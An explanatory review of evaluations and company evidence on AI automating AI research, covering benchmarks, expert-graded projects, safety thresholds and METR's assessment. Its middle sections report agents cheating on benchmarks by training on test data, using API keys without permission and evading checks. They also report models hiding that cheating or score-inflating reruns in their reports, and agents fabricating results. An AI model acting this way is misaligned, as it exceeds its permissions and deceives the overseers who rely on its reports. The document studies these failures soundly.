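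In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with three models, four tests and five hours per attempt. It scores each attempt by how much of the gap the agent closed:

score = (agent's result − untrained model) / (developer's version − untrained model)

Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. In the GSM8K row above, where the untrained model scores 21.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol would get (75.0 − 21.1) / (82.2 − 21.1) = 0.88. On BFCL, where it beat the developer, it would get 1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but often relied on a few familiar strategies and could not yet reliably plan and carry out a complete post-training process.

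### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model using only a CPU and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the average speedup over the original program. The table below lists the speedups Clark cites from Anthropic's reports. Its last column shows how long a training run that originally took an hour would take after each speedup.

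| Date | Model | Average speedup | New running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times | 21 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 3.6 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times | 2 minutes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times | 1.2 minutes |

A person is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4. The newest models far exceed that speedup, but it is unclear how long a person would need to reach 52, or whether most experts could. An average speedup can also hide large differences between runs, since speedups of 2, 2 and 152 have the same average as three runs of 52.

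These numbers are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic could train its large models. If a person can make a program four times as fast in a working day, the program was probably far from efficient. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years speeding up the code for their largest training runs. Those runs also involve problems that don't arise on one processor, such as coordinating thousands of chips.

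OpenAI has a similar task, NanoGPT, in which the agent tries to train a language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on one H100. The score is the percentage of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, a speedup of about 3.6 times. On this scale, Anthropic's last two results would be 96.7% and 98.1%, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points even though the program became 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI reports a substantial gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the task does not show that a model can run training at the largest scale.

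### Faster than what?

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also measures speed. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. Better kernels make models cheaper to train and use. The benchmark has 250 pieces of machine-learning code written in PyTorch, a popular software library, and models have to write faster kernels for them. Its measure, fastₚ, is the percentage of kernels that give correct results and are more than p times as fast as the original. For example, if 60 of 100 kernels are correct, and 30 of those 60 are faster than the original, including 10 that are more than twice as fast, then fast₁ is 30% and fast₂ is 10%.

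*AutoSci* (2026) summarizes the launch results. On short sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct and faster kernel for 36% of problems in one attempt and for 72% after ten rounds of feedback. The best model reached only 12% on single operations and 12% on whole models.

Such results depend heavily on which code the kernel is compared with. PyTorch normally runs operations one by one, but it can compile the code, which automatically combines many operations and speeds them up. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds is twice as fast as ordinary code that takes 10, but slower than compiled code that takes 4. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that compiled code is the fair comparison, because anyone can get that speed without an AI system. In July 2026, models rarely beat compiled code on operations limited by calculation speed, but they could beat ordinary PyTorch on operations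 limited by memory speed, where combining steps saves time.

### Cheating on a measured score

A measured score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but an agent gets full credit for a good score even if it obtained it in the wrong way. Agents in PostTrainBench sometimes trained their models on the test questions. Some downloaded and submitted a version that the developer had already tuned instead of training their own. Others found keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to create training data. Several groups of researchers have found that KernelBench's correctness checks are too weak, so incorrect kernels can pass.

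Rubrics make some of these tricks harder because the judge looks at how the agent got its results. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues still found that 10 of 646 attempts used forbidden sources, such as the original code for the paper being reproduced, and gave those attempts a score of zero.

PostTrainBench Lite combines the two kinds of grading. The score comes from a measurement, but a language model also checks for cheating and gives zero to any attempt where it finds some. This check is sensible, but it brings back some of the uncertainty of an AI judge, and a trick the judge misses still earns full credit.

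The agent's own summary is not a reliable check either. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's account, the model often played down or omitted its cheating when describing its solution to the user, even though it had called the same strategies cheating in its private reasoning. It also sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

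## Open-ended research projects judged by experts

Benchmarks for reproducing papers and improving models give the agent a fixed goal, such as a published result to match or a score to raise. Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test, decide what evidence would answer their question, and recognize when an approach has failed. No program can check these decisions, so in 2026 several groups gave agents whole research projects and had experts judge the results.

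### From peer review to shadow evaluations

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where experts review them. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, wrote three papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such evidence is weak because conference decisions depend heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one success.

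Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models often show. The agent had to find out whether researchers could separate a persona into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a real loss of accuracy, ignores harmless changes in the data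 and takes advantage of how TabPFN works.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each project it had web access, rented graphics processors, $3,000 for calls to the model, and five days, which the team later extended to six. It could also start subagents, which are separate runs of the model. One subagent reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else.

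| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade from the paper's author | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grade for originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Grade for clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Verdicts of the agent's own reviewer | 1 reject, 3 weak rejects | 10 weak rejects |
| Spending on the model | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| Spending on graphics processors | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
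| References in the agent's paper and in the original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

The agents did the engineering almost without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. People had to solve only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The literature reviews also impressed the papers' authors, who found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

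### Five ways to fail

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. It then argued in a paper that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot establish this. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

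Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five failings:

- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the failures as findings.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. When a review attacked the design of the research, they narrowed their claims and added caveats.
- They did not backtrack far enough. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned the whole approach, although they could have started a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts.
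- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of the money for model calls unspent, even though their own reviewer kept rejecting the paper.
- They lost track of instructions. The Personas agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

The collaborators disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into an early conclusion. The second problem would be easier for developers to fix, because a scaffold could force the agent to start again with a fresh subagent. This would do little for an agent that has no better ideas.

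The agents' own reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. If AI systems can recognize good research before they can produce it, developers could use their reviews as a training signal. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Having the agents' reviewer assess the original authors' papers too would be a simple test of whether it can tell good papers from poor ones. An outside AI reviewing tool from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, so not all AI reviews are reliable.

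### How much two rejections can show

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this but argue that the papers were unmistakably bad. The agents' own reviewer supports them on several points. For example, both its review and the human expert's included the criticism that the Personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

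The small number of projects is a more serious limit, because an agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The two rejections are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not do this work reliably, but weaker evidence that it could never do it.

The original authors also had months to work and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents did not use up their budgets and that the graders objected to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. The second point is stronger, because although the agents left most of their model budget unspent, the Personas agent spent 78% of its GPU budget, so computing power may have limited what it could try. The task also required a paper, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result when it had nothing better to report.

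The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check the effect of the scaffold. This agent made many of the same mistakes, but unlike the Opus agent, it spent its budget too quickly. It used the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It did find and use a dataset with real changes over time or between settings, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, although the team spent less time adapting Codex to the task.

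Stronger models have appeared since, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two in the title, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. Those tasks were different, so the results are only indirect evidence about research papers.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures the agent's result, and people then check how the agent achieved it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, from October. The agent had to invent a post-training method that worked better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of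 GPU time and no internet access.

The main result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

share of gain = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, for example, that would be a score of 63.5. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only improvements within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

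Both models claimed more than this. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. In the example above, if a useless method's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs would be about 1.9 points too high on average, which would look like 19% of SDPO's gain. The models knew that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new.

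Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the experiments did not support. Sol, which took part in both studies, reported a negative finding in the shadow evaluations but inflated its score in the other study. It may have behaved differently because the other study gave it a score to raise, but there were too few runs to be sure.

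Epoch AI also tested whether knowing the idea was enough. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. This qualifies the good engineering results from the shadow evaluations, because an agent can run experiments smoothly and still fail to get a new training method to work as well as it should.

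No human team worked under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because researchers mostly publish ideas that work, and many teams that look for a better training method probably find nothing. The average gain of several human teams with the same budget would be a fairer target than one successful paper. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the limited version, Fable 5's score may understate what the underlying model can do.

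### Larger sets of projects

Two other evaluations from autumn 2026 cover more projects. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an idea for following up a published paper and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Fixing the conditions in advance makes it harder for graders to mark an agent down just for choosing a different approach. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and none of the 135 papers met all of its conditions.

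Welleck also found a breach of research integrity in 114 of the papers (84%), most often a claim about work the agent had not done or a number that contradicted the agent's own records. Agents can therefore make false claims even when they have no single score to raise. The shadow evaluations may have avoided this partly because the main agent had instructions to check its subagents' work, and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results.

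FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, has 25 open machine-learning problems. Agents get 12 hours for each and must devise their own measures of progress, because they don't see the final evaluation. According to Radar Digital's article *FrontierML*, Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models in November, with an average score of 0.523, and no model reached the high-performance level on any problem. The article gives no human score, so it is unclear how 0.523 compares with what a skilled researcher could do in the same time.

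### How much of AI research is engineering?

Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. In this view, major inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Most progress comes from enlarging a working system, fixing what breaks and enlarging it again. Much of the other research involves running known experiments with different settings, which AI can also do. Even fairly uncreative systems could then improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

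Some researchers' expectations support this. For *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers, and most predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests of the time. Clark also cites an Anthropic experiment in which teams of agents beat a human-designed method on a safety-research problem, but acknowledges that the experiment was small and its result has not yet carried over to a production model.

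Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress overall. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents make a share f of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents did a share f of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole would go about twice as fast with f at 50%, and about 17 times as fast with f at 95%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of f, which none of these evaluations measures. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

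Clark's argument also needs agents that can do routine research reliably, and InnovationEval casts doubt on that. The agents were bad at deciding whether a higher score was real and whether a few bad results were reason enough to drop a method, which are both part of ordinary engineering. Human researchers can make these decisions and leave the rest to agents, which could speed up their work a great deal. But Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is about AI that builds its successor without human help, and such a system would have to make these decisions itself.

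## AI research automation as a company safety threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that sets a threshold for each of several dangerous abilities. Each company promises to add safeguards if one of its models reaches a threshold. All three policies cover the automation of AI research, because an AI system that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can test and control it. Coding benchmarks became evidence about this danger because much of AI research is programming and there was no direct test of whether a model could automate research.

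### Three companies, three thresholds

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to watch for signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help. It added a threshold for AI research a year later.

| Company | First threshold for AI research | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up AI progress | March 2025: the same two abilities as separate thresholds, with stricter security for the second |
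| OpenAI | December 2023: a model can do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a real research codebase (High), or can do AI research by itself (Critical) | April 2025: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant (High), or it outperforms human research scientists or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 (Critical) |
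| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a model could greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of progress in methods, or could automate all of it cheaply | September 2025: the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic defined a dramatic speedup as two years of average progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, within a single year, which is double the usual pace. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year. The threshold is therefore 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, growth in one year. Google DeepMind also gave a doubling as its example in February 2025. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, requires a fivefold speedup sustained for several months.

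METR (2026) points out that a company's own pace of progress is a lagging measure, because faster progress becomes visible only once a model has the new abilities. A warning therefore has to come from tests of what the current model can do.

### What failing and passing can prove

A benchmark can give some assurance by showing that a model lacks an ability. An entry-level researcher can fix ordinary bugs, so a model that can't fix them can't replace that researcher. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to support conclusions of this kind. A low score supports such a conclusion only if it reflects the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench understated its ability because of the scaffold and faulty grading.

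A high score on a coding benchmark does not show that a model has crossed the threshold, although it removes one reason to believe that the model is below it. A model that fixes every bug may still choose bad experiments, overlook a wrong result or lose track of a project after a week, and most coding benchmarks test for none of these failures.

There was already disagreement in 2024 about how much passing a test would mean in practice. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what would follow if AI could solve the engineering tests then under development. In one test, the AI had to replace part of a model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. In another, it had to find a timing error in code for graphics processors.

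Six of the eight researchers expected that an AI able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours, perhaps half. One put the share at 60%. If the other 40% took as long as before, that researcher could do at most 2.5 times (1/0.4) as much work. The researchers said that forming hypotheses was vital but fairly quick, and that coding and debugging took up much of their time even in senior positions.

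The other two thought the tests were too easy to mean much. One estimated that the first task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project" and considered another kind of bug far more important, where the code runs without error but the results are mathematically wrong. Six of the eight also doubted that AI would pass the tests soon.

### Anthropic's tests run out

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. These cards show that the argument from failure weakened during 2025. In May, Claude Opus 4 still fell short of the human standard on the training-speed task. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 far exceeded it, and Anthropic described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation.

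Anthropic then relied more on its staff. The median estimate among heavy users of Claude was that it made them about twice as productive. The mean was more than three times, which implies that a few people gave very high estimates.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a separate risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence behind this argument, which included research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

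METR (2026) found Anthropic's original report inadequate because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and did not consider that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

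There is good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) tried to update this result but ran into new problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much more.

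The survey estimate for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was that it made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not publish the question or say how long people spent answering it. The wording matters because "four times as productive" could mean four times as much code, four times as many finished tasks or the same research in a quarter of the time. Redwood Research argues that if Anthropic's leaders don't believe the figure, the company should say so or leave it out.

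By autumn, the cards also included estimates of how much faster progress had become. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5x from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from a later card for a Haiku model. These figures relate more directly to Anthropic's threshold than any coding score does, but they no longer come from a test that an outsider could repeat.

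### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of how its own researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

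These are measures of activity, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a mistake adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours on successful work. OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. There is better evidence of useful work in the fact that its researchers asked fewer questions in an internal support channel and one team stopped holding help sessions. People seem to have been getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues.

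OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. The table shows how often agents completed delegated tasks without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed over these months, which could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of debugging tasks and 20% of design tasks. If debugging grows from 10% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 44%. The changing mix could also have held the rate down, since OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more complex work over time.

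The counting method adds some uncertainty to OpenAI's September figures. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded the tasks that this agent could not judge. Agents may do worse on those tasks, since work that is hard to check is also harder for an agent to get right.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop". In the November interviews, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said the Codex agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents have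 begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, though the evidence is the researchers' own recollections.

### How the 2024 predictions held up

The eight researchers Owen interviewed had imagined tests that AI would have to pass before it could take over much of their work. By early 2026, agents were passing comparable tests. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always reached the experts' average score on METR's RE-Bench.

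Claude had taken over much less of the actual work. By Anthropic's own index, it led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came out. The Rundown AI reported that the share reached 26% in August. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The index leaves out the time Claude saves when it only assists, so the February figure doesn't mean it was useless. Even so, the majority's prediction looks more accurate for late 2026 than for when the scores rose.

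The two sceptics were right that these tests leave out important work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval also struggled with decisions that take little time but determine whether the rest of the work is worth anything.

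### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time people examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. The team used results for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main public figure for how much faster Anthropic's models improved comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on tasks with checkable answers into one scale. After October 2025, the models improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on the method. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9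 across different analyses.

When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have improved relatively slowly before, which would make its recent progress look like a greater acceleration, or it may really have pulled ahead. In either case, 1.9 is a poor estimate for the AI industry as a whole.

METR's broader judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. But METR understood that AI could not yet, by itself, make major contributions to the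 most important parts of model training.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not conduct the assessment, went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

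This disagreement is about small differences in an uncertain number. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly two depends more on judgement than on measurement.

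### Did AI cause the speedup?

A faster pace of progress doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. It had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

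Earlier data show why those other causes deserve attention. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They began to appear in 2024, so they can't fully explain an acceleration that started in October 2025. But their effect was at least as large as the one METR measured, and it came when AI was doing far less of the research. Another new training method could have had a similar effect.

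Some of the evidence concerns inputs to research, such as the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because agents often write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

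The best causal evidence would come from a controlled trial in which some researchers work with agents and others without. METR has found such trials increasingly hard to run. A company would also have to take agents away from some of its researchers for months while racing its competitors. The Rundown AI reports a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, but it suggests that few would volunteer to work without agents.

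### Lists of tasks and sets of metrics

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes to track the work itself. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to estimate which of them AI could do. Its entries for computer scientists are too general to be useful here, so Epoch AI wrote a list of more than 60 tasks at AI companies. The list covers six stages of research:

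- Decide what to work on.
- Design ideas and plans.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, tests and hardware.
- Analyze the results.
- Communicate the findings.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. This level is close to Anthropic's definition of "leading". At 5, AI needs little or no human help.

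Such a list makes it easier to see what a benchmark leaves out. SWE-bench Verified, for example, covers part of the third stage and almost none of the first. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are subjective and that automated research may not resemble human research. For instance, AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, so that task could disappear without being automated.

Adding up the tasks is harder than listing them. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories, but an important decision, such as stopping a large training run, may take only one sentence. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, which gives planning too little weight if it is quick but essential, as researchers described it in Owen's interviews. Claude also supplied some of the ratings in Anthropic's index. A figure of 26% could therefore overstate or understate how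 much of the progress depends on Claude.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, because each can mislead by itself. Some concern how far automation has gone:

- how researchers spend their time
- how many researchers a company employs
- how a company divides its computing power
- what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital instead of staff.

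A fall in headcount could come from a budget cut, but it would be stronger evidence of research automation if spending on agents rose and researchers stopped writing code at the same time.

Other metrics deal with control, which benchmark scores and speed estimates don't measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record which important decisions they leave to AI, what their agents are allowed to do, how many errors human reviewers miss and how often an AI system tries to subvert its instructions. They define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A company whose agents double the number of experiments may need twice as much checking, so the gap can widen even if the agents make no more mistakes than people do.

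The metrics are also meant to show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish some figures on the extent of automation, but far less on errors that reviewers missed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to consider some data too sensitive to publish, and suggest that governments collect it confidentially and release industry-wide totals.

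### What the companies stand to gain

AI companies have reasons to want both high and low figures. Fast progress attracts customers and investors. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an article about why businesses should spend more on AI, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published its assessment. But a speedup above a safety threshold can bring costly safeguards and more attention from regulators.

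Anthropic's public statement in August was towards the low side, and METR told readers that the public risk report understated the acceleration. The companies' motives are hard to infer from this because both Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for restraint. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist asked for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its September figures. A high figure also supports that request.

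METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it. The assessment is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered to its conclusions, but readers have to take its judgement on trust.

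An accurate measurement also does little good if nothing slows down when a company reaches a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI reported that in the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analyzed, but researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
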